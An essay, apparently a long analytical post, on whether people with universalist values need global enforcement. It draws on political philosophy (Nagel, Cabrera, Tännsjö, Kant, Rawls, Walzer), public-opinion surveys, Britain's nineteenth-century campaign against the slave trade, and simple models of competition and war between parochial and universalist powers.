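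A 1% advantage in speed could matter a great deal. Suppose two groets set out at the same time from stars ten light-years apart, one travels 1% faster, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the slower group gets a sphere about 500 light-years in radius, and the faster group gets everything beyond it. If both travel so close to the speed of light that the advantage is only 0.01%, the radius grows to about 50,000 light-years, roughly that of the Milky Way's disc. Much therefore depends on whether burning more resources still adds useful speed when both groups are already travelling very fast. Carlsmith said he was not an expert on the physics.

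Locusts are the extreme case of a wider problem, which is that some values put their holders at a disadvantage in competition. People who want to look after frail biological humans have a weakness that others can attack. Those who don't mind what their successors value can save the effort of passing on their own values, and those who never ask whether they are making a mistake can act sooner. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. An audience member pointed out that such differences could disadvantage bad values too. Carlsmith agreed that he had made the problem look worse by choosing the most dangerous competitor he could imagine, and he saw some hope in the possibility that real competition would never produce it.

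Carlsmith was also unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight one another, and if any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, they would be too. Their world might be as varied as an ecosystem. But competition might remove joy, beauty and concern for the weak, or create a great deal of suffering. He thought the bad outcomes plausible enough that people should not just let competition run its course.

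He concluded that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least where locust-like values are involved. People might have to ban the creation of beings with such values, or limit space settlement, population growth, new technology and military power. These measures frightened him and reminded him of the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority enforcing them might become totalitarian, or it might shut out anyone who could do better, as a guild or monopoly does, and end learning and experiment. He warned that people who ask for more control usually imagine their favourite version of it and may get another.

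The restraint might not work either. An authority would have to detect competition inside its own institutions as well as between settlements, and keep its own values from changing for the worse without preventing all change. It would also have to deal with partial cases, where people who begin by seeking power for some purpose may come to want it for its own sake, and each small step in that direction may help them compete. A society that had restrained its own competition might also lose to aliens that had not, though Carlsmith guessed that there are none within reach.

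### Stopping a minority, or holding the border

Less drastic responses may be enough. If locusts hold 1% of all resources, the holders of the other 99% could stop them without creating a permanent world government, as Christiano suggested for majorities in general. But they would have to agree early, perhaps before the locusts had harmed anyone, and keep watching for new ones. A coalition that did this reliably forever would amount to a singleton.

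The other possibility is that locusts could never conquer anyone who resisted. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that defence would have the advantage in space in most respects, so leaving locusts unrestrained would lose perhaps 20% of the future's value. The commenter still wanted precautions while the question remained open. In his reply to Stone, Finnveden gave one reason to expect strong defences. An attacker has to concentrate energy on a tiny, very distant target, which the defender can keep moving unpredictably. He didn't put much weight on this argument, but thought it less than 50% likely that attack would have the advantage. People's confidence in defence surprised Carlsmith.

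Strong defences would protect what each group holds, which is all that a parochial group needs. They would do nothing about places that locusts settled first, or about neighbours who gradually became like locusts. The next table compares the three dangers for a group that holds a tenth of everything, using linear values and a v of 0.2 for the universalist group. It assumes that whatever the locusts hold is worth nothing.

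| What happens | Parochial group's total | Universalist group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| A catastrophe destroys everything | 0 | 0 |
| A race burns two fifths of everything | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Locusts fill all the other regions, but the group's border holds | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both groups lose the same proportion of what they value to the catastrophe and to the race. Only the locusts give universalists a special reason to want enforcement, because the universalist group loses almost two thirds of what it values to them and the parochial group loses nothing.

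Strong borders also leave universalists short of allies. Parochial groups would fear the locusts and help restrain them if borders were weak, but behind strong borders they can ignore the problem, and the universalists may be unable to do anything about it. Aviel Parrack, another commenter on Stone's post, had opposed strong government in space partly because he expected defence to have the advantage. He changed his mind when he realised that the same advantage would protect a settlement that practised torture from ships sent to stop it. If defence has the advantage, universalists would need to get their rules accepted before the settlers left.

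## Do universal moral principles require a world state?

Even if settlers accepted a rule before they left, someone might have to enforce it afterwards. Political philosophers have long argued about a similar problem on Earth. Many people believe that everyone has certain rights, such as a right not to be tortured or to have enough food, but each person depends mostly on their own state to uphold them. Some philosophers conclude that anyone who believes in such rights should want a world state, which would have the kind of powers that national governments have now.

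Universal moral principles require a world state only if the duties they impose must be enforceable, only a central body could enforce them, and that body would stay within its remit. Most philosophers in this debate accept that some moral principles hold across borders, so they mainly disagree about enforcement.

### Does justice need a sovereign?

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could discover the principles of justice by reasoning, but could live by them only under a sovereign. In *The Problem of Global Justice*, Thomas Nagel (2005) defended this claim without relying on Hobbes's view that justice rests on self-interest.

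In Nagel's version, a just society depends on large numbers of people following the same rules for a long time. A person who follows the rules alone achieves little, so everyone needs assurance that the others will follow them too, much as Friedman's donors did. Nagel thought that in a large population only a central authority with a monopoly on force can give this assurance. People need such an authority even if most of them want to be just, because someone has to set the rules and a few rebels can undermine the system. If this is right, full justice for the whole world is impossible without a world government.

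Hobbes himself saw no need for a world state. He thought anarchy among states causes less misery than anarchy among individuals, because rulers protect their own subjects' work even though they are always ready to fight each other. Nagel pointed out that this answer is less satisfying for anyone whose concern for justice goes beyond their own welfare. Living in a stable and just state can be enough for people with parochial values, but not for people with universalist values.

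What they should do about it depends on where duties of justice come from. On the view Nagel calls cosmopolitan, everyone owes fairness to everyone else, and states are only tools for achieving it. Being born in a poor country is as much a matter of luck as being born into a poor family, so it would be inconsistent to want fair institutions at home but not globally. Someone who holds this view and accepts Hobbes's premise has a reason to create a global sovereign.

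On the political view, which Nagel thought was probably correct, duties of equality arise only between people who already share a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws and also makes those laws in their name, so it owes them a justification for any arbitrary inequality that results. Foreigners have no such claim. A country's immigration policy may affect them greatly, but the country doesn't make the policy in their name or ask them to accept it. People have no duty to form a shared state, just as they have no duty to marry and have children. On this view, the same premise about sovereignty means that full duties of justice stop at the border, and the lack of a world state is nothing to regret.

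Nagel thought that other duties apply across borders. In his view, better-off people should help anyone in extreme poverty, and nobody may violate another person's bodily integrity or freedom of religion. The group in the opening case could hold his political view and still object to cruelty in every region, but it would have no duty of justice to make other regions as well off as its own.

The argument from assurance is also weaker for prohibitions. Contributing to a fair economic system may be pointless unless others contribute, but anyone can refrain from torture whatever others do. Potential victims still need protection from people who want to torture them, but assuring those people that others will comply won't stop them.

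Nagel admitted that citizenship is a matter of luck, so an arbitrary fact determines who may complain about arbitrary inequality. The political theorist Luis Cabrera (2017), in *Global Government Revisited*, calls such arguments circular because they say that citizens owe justice only to each other on the grounds that they have the relevant relationship only with each other. Attila Mráz (2010), in *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice*, argues that Nagel's own reasons for leaving a state of nature also support creating a global authority. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, question whether people need a state before they owe one another more than humanitarian aid. They discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which already make rules for much of the world.

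Amartya Sen objects to making justice depend on a sovereign. In *Ethics and the Foundation of Global Justice* (2017), he points out that people need some idea of justice before they can argue that a state would promote it. They can also compare imperfect arrangements. Opponents of slavery didn't have to agree on what a perfectly just society would look like, or claim that abolition would produce one. Sen accepts that a global sovereign might help greatly, but thinks people can recognise and reduce injustice without one. Someone with linear values would welcome each reduction. Hobbes's premise, even if true, settles the question only for someone who thinks that nothing short of full justice counts.

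### Cabrera's case for a world state

Cabrera doubts that gradual improvement within the present system would be enough. He made a moral case for world government in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) and returned to it in his 2017 essay. He starts from the premise that all people have equal moral standing and have rights to food, housing, education and health care, and to freedom from torture and slavery. By his figures, about 1.5 billion people lacked basic necessities when he wrote the essay.

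He thinks states would continue to neglect outsiders even if they became more decent, because of biases built into the system. Leaders favour the voters or elites who keep them in power. People also expect a government to look after its own population first, so one that gave priority to global justice might be failing in its duty. Finally, each country judges its own case, so it tends to underestimate what it owes others. James Madison used the same point to argue for a strong federal government in the United States.

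Cabrera's remedy is a system of binding, democratic global institutions, including a parliament, courts and an executive. They would leave each decision to the lowest suitable level. They would need some force to intervene when a state abused its people on a large scale, but Cabrera would divide that force between global and regional bodies. He assumes states would eventually give up their nuclear weapons.

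In his *Author's Response* to critics (2017), Cabrera made explicit his premises that political institutions are responsible for covering everyone in their territory and for making everyone comply with their duties. Private organisations, by contrast, can choose whom to help. He therefore thinks that networks of cities or charities can be useful but can't be a complete solution.

A world state might not carry out this task, though. Existing states are also supposed to protect everyone in their territory, and they don't always do so. One of Cabrera's own examples is India's Dalits, once called untouchables, whose activists have asked the United Nations and the European Parliament to put pressure on the Indian government. A world court would have the real advantage of giving them another place to appeal. But a world government would also judge complaints against itself, and nobody outside it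 could correct its decisions. Its leaders would still favour the people who kept them in power, so animals and other beings without votes would get only what voters were willing to give them.

Cabrera regards a world state as a means of protecting rights, and would reject it if it threatened to harm rights much more than it protected them. Many of his opponents agree that rights should be enforceable. His argument therefore depends mostly on the prediction that a world state would enforce rights better than separate states do, without abusing its power.

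### Tännsjö's case for starting with despotism

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö relies more heavily on the claim that enforcement must be centralized. In his 2008 book *Global Democracy*, he argued that neither cooperation between states nor shared sovereignty could deal effectively with war, global injustice and environmental problems. His explanation in *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019) is that each country is tempted to free-ride, and its politicians must serve their own citizens to stay in power. He argues that only legislation for the whole world would change this.

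The same problem makes a world government hard to create, because no country wants to give up its army until it's confident that the others will too. In his book, Tännsjö proposed that the United Nations should gradually acquire a parliament and an army, but he came to think that global warming left too little time for this. As a last resort, he hoped that the members of the UN Security Council would seize power together, with support from a worldwide popular movement. He argues that the movement wouldn't need a majority, citing a survey in which only 8% of Egyptians and 16% of Tunisians said they had taken part in the protests of the Arab Spring. States would have no right to leave the new order, but it would soon lose support unless it restricted itself to global warming, and democracy would come later. Nagel also thought that effective but illegitimate global power would probably have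 to come before global justice.

Tännsjö's plan would work only if the new authority stayed within its remit, and he gives little reason to expect this. To stop global warming and resettle refugees, it would need powers over energy, farming, migration and taxation in every country, so even its intended remit would be very wide. He expects it to offer democracy because a global despotism would be unstable without legitimacy. But it would also have to be strong enough to stop any state from leaving, and an authority that strong might be able to rule without anyone's approval.

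At first, the authority would have no army, so it would have to rely on powerful member states to enforce its decisions. Each would prefer to leave enforcement to the others, which is the problem Tännsjö wanted to escape.

Ilya Somin argues in a Cato Institute essay that a few major powers could solve such problems by agreement. The United States, the European Union, China, India and Japan produce most of the world's greenhouse gases. Each is so large that a deal would probably collapse without it, so none could expect to free-ride. By contrast, one person's signature rarely made a difference in Forethought's contract with 1,000 possible signers.

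Somin also cites the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that greatly reduced pollution harmful to the ozone layer. The treaty is good evidence that some global problems don't need a central enforcer. Climate change has been harder to address. Tännsjö cites figures showing that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 1.6% in 2017 and were projected to rise by 2.7% in 2018. A country may not want an agreement enough to join, even if staying out would wreck it.

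### Universal principles without a world state

Kant is probably the most famous critic of world government among philosophers with universal principles, but he accepted much of the case for it. In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that the only rational way for states to escape endless war is to submit to common, coercive laws, as individuals have done, and form a state that would eventually include all nations. He thought existing states would refuse to join this world republic, so he proposed a federation as a "negative surrogate" for it, though he admitted that a federation would always leave a danger of war.

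Kant also thought it wrong to force states to join. He argued that people living without law may compel one another to accept it, but that states already have laws of their own. He held that no state should interfere by force in another's constitution or government, and that one state's bad example does not injure others. For Kant, then, letting other peoples govern themselves was itself a universal principle.

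Kant opposed a universal monarchy partly because he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, until a "soulless despotism" collapses into anarchy. Tännsjö replies that a world government could stay out of matters where its size would weaken its laws, and that some problems can only be dealt with globally. Size alone doesn't seem to have the effect Kant feared. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, and has been a federal democracy for most of its history since independence. But India has rivals, and its citizens can emigrate, so its record is weak evidence about a world government.

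John Rawls, the American philosopher best known for his theory of justice within a single society, followed Kant in rejecting a world government in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his prediction that such a government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil strife as regions tried to win their freedom. He preferred a society of peoples who keep their treaties, don't attack one another, and help peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions. Nagel explains that Rawls thought different kinds of relationship call for different principles, so the equality that citizens owe one another doesn't automatically extend to the whole world.

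Rawls still supported some global enforcement. He thought an ideal version of the United Nations could condemn human rights violations in any country and, in grave cases, respond with economic sanctions or even military intervention. On the ladder of arrangements, this counts as enforced rules on a few matters. He objected to a world government with all the usual powers of a central government. His prediction doesn't count against a body with a few limited powers unless that body would later acquire more.

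Thomas Pogge, who wanted to extend Rawls's principles of justice to the whole world, would disperse sovereignty across several levels rather than choose between fully sovereign states and an all-powerful centre. States would have the final say on some matters, and a world government with its own means of enforcement would have it on others. One difficulty is who decides which level a disputed matter belongs to. A world government could use that authority to enlarge its own powers, and states could use it to keep whatever powers they like.

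In *Moral Cosmopolitanism*, Pavel Dufek argues that a middle position is tenable only for people who first moderate their moral aims. This seems right for anyone who, like Cabrera, wants complete coverage and full compliance. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst abuses can accept more gaps in both, and so needs a central enforcer less.

### A government that nobody could leave

Somin's main argument against world government also starts from concern for people everywhere. He supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and considers nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He especially values people's ability to "vote with their feet". One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about politics. Someone deciding where to live makes a choice that matters, so they have much more reason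 to learn about the alternatives.

If a world government became oppressive, its subjects would have nowhere else to go. It would not have to compete with other governments for workers and investment. There would also be no freer society to set an example, as Western countries did for Eastern Europe before the fall of communism.

A federal constitution could leave room for choice and competition, but Somin doubts that it would last. In the United States, Canada and Australia, the central government has tended to gain power over time, and crises make constitutional limits harder to defend. He adds that a 1% annual risk of dictatorship comes to 37% over a century. That figure is the chance of avoiding dictatorship, and the risk is 63%.

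Somin's case therefore depends mostly on the claim that a central body would not stay within its remit. He concedes that a world government could give people more choice if it removed barriers to migration and left other policies to national and regional governments, but he doesn't trust it to do so.

The option to leave also protects only those who can use it. Some people can't leave because their own government stops them or no other country will admit them, and a caged animal has no choice. Someone who wants everyone to be able to leave may therefore want a global rule that forces every government to let people go. Somin would expand migration rights through national reforms and international agreements, but a government that imprisons people for trying to leave has little reason to sign such an agreement or keep to it.

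### One law or many paths

Cabrera's list of rights is a standard for every society to meet. The American political theorist Michael Walzer contrasted two kinds of universalism in *Nation and Universe*, a pair of lectures he gave in 1989. One is "covering-law" universalism, the view that a single correct account of justice or the good life applies to everyone. People who believe they have found that account may feel entitled to spread it.

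Walzer called the alternative "reiterative" universalism and illustrated it with a passage from the Bible. The prophet Amos tells the Israelites that God, who brought them out of Egypt, also brought the Philistines and the Syrians out of other lands. On this view, each people has its own liberation and doesn't have to copy another's. All peoples have an equal claim to choose how to live, even though their choices will differ.

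Someone with this outlook has universalist values, because they care about how every people lives. But no ruler could satisfy them just by giving every people excellent laws, since those peoples would not have chosen the laws themselves.

We can add this concern to the earlier model. Suppose a group has a tenth of all resources. It values each unit of resources at up to 0.6 for how well life goes there, plus 0.4 if the inhabitants govern themselves. Its own region is worth 1 per unit. The other regions govern themselves, but the group rates how well life goes there at 0.3 out of 0.6, so they are worth 0.7 per unit and the total is 0.73. If the group took over and made life everywhere as good as possible, the other regions would be worth 0.6 per unit and the total would fall to 0.64, so the group should refuse total control even if it could have it without a fight.

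Now suppose that the others are cruel and the group rates life in their regions at −1. Its total is then −0.44, so control would be better than doing nothing. But if a ban on cruelty raised the rating to 0.3 and otherwise left people to govern themselves, the total would be 0.73 again. This group would lose by going beyond a ban to full control, whereas the group in the opening case, which also had linear values, stood to gain. The result depends on how much the group values self-government. If self-government added less than 0.3 per unit, the group would again prefer control.

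Walzer also gave more practical reasons for keeping power distributed, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He didn't see how a global state could accommodate the present range of cultures and religions, because some of them can survive only with a degree of separation. He also thought that people do best when many agents pursue their many values, and that it is a delusion to expect a single agent to pursue them all. Somin would agree about the single agent but might be less happy about the separation, because communities that want it may also want to restrict migration.

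Self-determination also raises the question of who speaks for a people. Cabrera observes that warnings about threats to diversity typically come from one group that claims to speak for a whole society. Hindu nationalist writers and officials in India, for example, have portrayed Dalit activists as disloyal for seeking support abroad. If rule by a dominant group counts as self-determination, distributed power may protect that group from outsiders while leaving minorities with no protection from it. Walzer accepted some limits on self-determination, and had earlier defended armed intervention to stop massacres and enslavement.

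Peoples may also need protection from one another. A people that a stronger neighbour can conquer or bully doesn't fully govern itself, so someone who values self-determination everywhere has a reason to want an enforced rule against conquest. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who wants to protect people from the arbitrary power of others, argues that citizens of a free state are not secure unless their state is also safe from domination. He considers a world state infeasible and would instead rely on international agencies and alliances of weaker states. The political theorist Nancy Kokaz argues that local communities may need a global state strong enough to protect them from the excesses of global capitalism.

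A rule against conquest would let each people decide most matters for itself, but whoever enforced it would need the power to defeat the strongest state. A coalition could enforce the rule without governing anyone if enough of its members were willing to fight for a people whose fate did not affect them.

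## Have people and states with universalist values sought global enforcement?

Few governments have been willing to fight for people whose fate does not affect their own citizens. The United States withdrew from Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died there. Britain was an exception when it spent sixty years in the nineteenth century trying to end other countries' slave trade. In surveys, however, most people say they would support a world government with limited powers. Their answers may be a poor guide to what their governments will do, and universalist values may not be the cause of either the answers or the governments' actions.

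### What universalists support

Economists measure universalism by asking people to divide money between someone close to them and a stranger. For *Moral Universalism and the Structure of Ideology* (2019), Enke, Rodríguez-Padilla and Zimmermann surveyed about 15,000 people in seven countries. Each person divided a hypothetical $100 ten times between a random compatriot and a member of one of their own groups, such as their extended family, their neighbours or people with the same hobbies. Other questions involved foreigners. Someone who always splits the money equally counts as fully universalist.

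This measures how evenly people spread their concern, not how much they care. Someone who would give a cent each to a cousin and a stranger scores the same as someone who would split everything they own between them. The standard is also demanding, since someone who gives the stranger $30 out of $100 falls short of it but still cares about strangers.

In the five Western countries, universalists wanted the government to spend more on foreign aid, welfare and the environment, and less on the military, the police and border control. But when Enke and colleagues asked about peacekeeping and humanitarian missions abroad, universalists wanted to spend more than other people did. Their view of armies therefore seems to depend on whom the army protects, rather than on a general dislike of force. In Brazil and South Korea, universalism explained very little about people's policy views.

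Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked 63,788 people in 60 countries similar questions about splitting the local equivalent of $1,000. On average, people gave about $630 to the person closer to them and $370 to the stranger. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the recipient already has, this split implies that the stranger gets about 0.59 times as much weight as the closer person. About 27% of people split the money equally overall, and only 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Almost everyone therefore gave strangers some weight, though usually less than they gave their own group.

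In the same survey, universalists were more likely to favour reducing inequality, accepting immigrants, and helping the poor and protecting the environment worldwide. They were less likely to want a strong military. These differences were fairly small, and even smaller in poorer countries. When asked whether the government should focus on its own country's poor rather than the poor elsewhere, people who split money equally between a compatriot and a foreigner differed by only about 0.17 points on a four-point scale from those who gave the foreigner nothing. Even the most universalist respondents agreed, on average, that the government should put its own poor first. So someone can treat foreigners as equals in a private choice and still want a state that favours its citizens.

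The money game may understate universalism. *How to properly measure moral universalism*, by Boyer-Kassem and Duchene, suggests that some Americans give more to the American because they want both people to get the same material benefit. Telling participants to imagine two people with equal incomes may also lead them to forget about very poor countries, where few people earn as much as an average American.

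Cappelen and colleagues asked six policy questions, but none was about a world government or binding global rules, so their results can't show whether universalists want either.

### Who wants a world government?

*Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli 2024) reports surveys about world government of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, conducted between 2017 and 2021. The researchers randomly varied the proposal each person saw. Some people read only that there would be a world government. Others read that it would be democratic, that it would deal only with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or both. In the last round, some versions mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic instead.

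| Proposed world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, counting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

People were randomly assigned a version, so the wording must have caused the differences in support. Adding a limit or a vote raised support by almost 20 percentage points, with each country weighted equally. Many people who reject a central authority with unspecified powers would apparently accept one with a short list of tasks. But the proposals left out what such a government would cost and what it would do to a country that disobeyed, so people were endorsing its aims and elections more than its power to enforce anything.

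Support was generally higher in countries that were populous, poor, weak or unfree. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people there may expect to gain influence, money or rights. If so, someone with purely parochial values could give the same answer as a universalist. The United States was the only country where majorities rejected every version, with opposition ranging from 55% for a democratic government limited to global issues to 70% for the version described without details.

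Comparing the two large surveys gives little sign that more universalist countries are more in favour of world government. Egypt, India, Indonesia and Hungary were among the seven countries most in favour of the democratic, limited version, but all four were among the 15 least universalist of the 60 countries in the money game. The United States was more universalist than about two thirds of those 60 countries. The comparison is crude because the surveys used different samples, and universalists within each country might still be the strongest supporters.

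A doctoral thesis, *Who on earth wants global democracy* (Ghassim 2020), comes closer to testing that. Ghassim surveyed people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States about a directly elected world parliament and government. Support was associated with people's values and interests, and especially with the beliefs that global democracy is necessary to deal with problems such as war and climate change and that the public should take part in world politics. The first belief would give a parochial person a reason to support global democracy too. Majorities favoured the idea in all five countries, including the United States, so American opinion seems to depend a good deal on the wording.

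Support for a new institution also doesn't mean that people are unhappy with the present ones. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found, in a survey of a similar size, that most people don't consider global governance highly undemocratic.

According to *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), people in rich countries often support sending money abroad, but policymakers rarely propose it. Experiments in the United States and four Western European countries tested support for a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. The researchers found no sign that people exaggerated their support to look good, and about six in ten preferred a political programme that included the scheme. Voters may sincerely support such a policy and still choose between parties on other grounds.

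### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain dominated the Atlantic slave trade between 1791 and 1805, when its ships carried 52% of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves. By 1805, its colonies also produced more than half the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, after sixteen years of petitions and defeated bills. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes what followed as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

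British campaigners expected other countries to follow their example. Most slave-trading states agreed in principle to end the trade, but they wouldn't let British warships search their merchant ships. A slave trader could therefore escape the Royal Navy by raising another country's flag. Britain wanted treaties that allowed each side to search the other's ships and set up courts with judges from both countries. These courts would be able to condemn ships equipped to carry slaves, even if none were aboard. When persuasion failed, Britain turned to bribes, threats and eventually force.

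| Year | What Britain did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1831 | Agreed with France on mutual searches | French anger at the searches forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845 |
| 1839 | Authorised searches of Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent | Portugal accepted a satisfactory treaty in 1842 |
| 1841 | Claimed a right to check whether ships under the American flag were really American | Britain backed down after fierce American opposition |
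| 1845 | Authorised searches of Brazilian ships | The trade to Brazil continued |
| 1850 | Sent warships into Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships | Brazil agreed to end the trade |
| 1858 | Began searches in Cuban waters | Britain withdrew after American protests |

The United States finally agreed to mutual searches of ships suspected of slave trading in 1862, during its civil war, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Britain, which had the world's most powerful navy, forced Portugal and Brazil to accept its ban on the slave trade but gave way to France and the United States, which were strong enough to resist.

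Britain never tried to create a world authority. The treaties bound their members on one subject and left them to govern themselves in everything else. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes them as one of the first international treaty regimes, based on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian norm, by military means if necessary. This was global enforcement of the limited kind, except that Britain did nearly all the enforcing.

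The patrols achieved little for decades. They took up more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). They captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but traders carried about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. The decisive change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed its own law against the trade and was willing to enforce it on land. British attacks had helped to bring about this law, which did more than years of patrols at sea. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80% of the end of the trade to direct British efforts.

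They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%. The difference equals the figure for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with another item.) By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

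Very little of the money went on enforcement, though: naval, legal and diplomatic costs came to only 0.05% of national income a year, less than modern aid costs. Most of the rest was what Britain lost by giving up its own slave trade and making its own colonies less competitive. Britain therefore sacrificed far more money to follow the rule than to impose it on others. The heavier burdens of enforcement were the deaths and the risk of war.

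British consumers also undermined their navy's campaign against the slave trade. In 1846, Parliament removed the duties that had protected sugar grown in British colonies, where slavery had ended. Demand for sugar grown by slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa exceeded 78,000 people a year, close to their peak in the 1780s.

### Universal concern or domestic politics?

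By the mid-eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was wrong because it violated everyone's right to liberty, but almost nobody campaigned against it before the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that universal concern led people to disapprove of slavery but was not enough to make them accept sacrifices to end it.

They think the willingness to pay came from Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. Dissenters saw slavery as one part of a corrupt system that also included the aristocracy and the established Church, both of which oppressed them. Many also believed that God would punish England for its sins. This gave them a domestic reason to interfere abroad. In 1851, one campaigner argued that Britain had to reform America or America would corrupt Britain. The Dissenters also had little respect for African cultures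 and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers.

Dissenters were never close to a majority. The three largest groups made up about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s. But after the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21% of voters, and the gap between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither party could safely ignore them. In 1841, when the government proposed to cut the duties on foreign sugar, the opposition sided with the abolitionists, 33 of the government's supporters deserted it, and the government fell. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians support a moral minority's cause because they need its votes, even though its members may not vote with them on anything else.

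Some evidence suggests that universalism mattered more than this. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, studied members of Parliament who debated the abolition of slavery in the colonies in 1833. Members with industrial interests were more likely to vote against slavery. They also used more words associated with fairness and avoiding harm, even in speeches on other subjects. Money explains part of the pattern, since only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, while 30% of members with merchant interests did. But titled aristocrats, only 7% of whom had such links, supported abolition less than the merchants did and were the least universalist in their speeches.

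This weakens the claim that universal concern did little, but it is about ending slavery under British rule, and a member who voted for that might have objected to attacking Brazil. Speeches are also an uncertain guide to motives, because politicians choose words they expect to persuade. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, a historian says antislavery became a movement partly because it was useful to very different groups.

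Domestic politics seems to me the better explanation of the timing and persistence of the campaign.

Parliament acted when governments needed Dissenters' support, and it continued to act while the Dissenters held the balance between the parties. But the Dissenters' cause would have been much less popular without the widespread belief that slavery wronged the slaves themselves.

Britain increased its efforts in the campaign even though other countries contributed almost nothing, which also doesn't fit the idea that people contribute to shared aims only if others do. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that joint action can lead each country to question whether it is contributing more than its share, while a country acting alone may take pride in setting an example. National pride, a parochial motive, may therefore have helped sustain a universalist policy.

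One case can't show how often any of this happens. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most extreme example they could find, and they regard it as the only clear one. They infer from its rarity that purely universal concern is almost never strong enough to make a society make large sacrifices for foreigners.

### Remaking other states

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks universalist values can make states interfere too much in other countries. In *The Great Delusion* (2018), he argues that because liberals believe everyone has the same basic rights, they have a reason to intervene wherever a government violates those rights. He therefore expects a liberal state with no serious rival, such as the United States after the Cold War, to try to turn other countries into liberal democracies. He thinks this leads to repeated wars and usually fails, because nationalism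 makes people resist foreign control and other major powers feel threatened.

Royce, who works at a university in Moscow, argues in *The Behavior of Particularistic and Universalistic States* (2025) that universalist states intrude on others far more than their own safety requires. They take sides in distant disputes and come to see anyone who opposes them as wicked. Other states gain little by giving way, so they join forces against the universalist state. Royce's main example is Russia and China, which became partners against the United States after both had given up communism as a creed for the whole world.

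Britain's campaign against the slave trade provides some evidence of resistance. French anger over British naval searches damaged relations between the two countries for years, and French abolitionists came under pressure to distance themselves from their British allies. In Cuba, a British consul's efforts to free illegally imported slaves ended badly. After a slave revolt in 1844, the authorities harshly suppressed free black people and banned searches of plantations for illegal slaves. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly.

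But the campaign succeeded despite resistance. The trade ended, and the norm against it has lasted. Banning one practice also requires much less change from other countries than becoming liberal democracies would, so they may have less reason to resist.

Critics of Mearsheimer often reply that strong states interfere with weak ones whatever values the strong states hold. Empires conquered their neighbours long before anyone spoke of universal human rights, and American leaders have often had strategic reasons for interventions that they defended in moral terms. Defenders of liberal foreign policy add that many countries have joined liberal alliances and institutions by choice. Liberal values can also restrain a state, as Kant's opposition to forcible interference shows.

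Royce's version has further problems. Royce says that states without a universalist creed are free to act cautiously but won't necessarily do so, which means that almost nothing such a state does could count against the theory. Royce also classes Nazi Germany as partly universalist because the Nazis wanted to impose a racial hierarchy far beyond Germany, but they wanted this chiefly for the benefit of their own group. Russia and China might have become partners whatever they believed, since both want to limit American power.

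### When universalists disagree

No power has ever brought the whole world under its rules, so history can't show how universalists would use a world authority. But universalists can be dangerous to one another. China and the Soviet Union both professed communism, and they fought over their border in 1969.

The earlier model can show why. Suppose two powers with linear values each hold half of everything. A war would destroy a fifth of everything, good and bad alike, and the winner would impose its own rules on the rest. As before, v is the value each power places on a unit that the other runs.

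| | Peace | War with an even chance of winning | Odds needed to prefer war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial, v = 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Above 62.5% |
| Universalist, v = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Above 87.5% |
| Universalist, v = −1 | 0 | 0 | Above 50% |

Two parochial powers both lose by fighting unless one is clearly stronger. Two universalist powers that detest each other's rules don't both lose, even when evenly matched, because each welcomes the other's losses. If both are slightly overconfident and believe they have a 55% chance of winning, both will prefer war. Defeat would also lower a universalist power's total by 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a parochial power, because the universalist would lose its territory and also hate the rules the winner imposed there.

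A promise to respect borders may not reassure two universalist powers, since each knows that the other still objects to what happens across the border. Parochial powers may want each other's land, but they don't object to what happens there.

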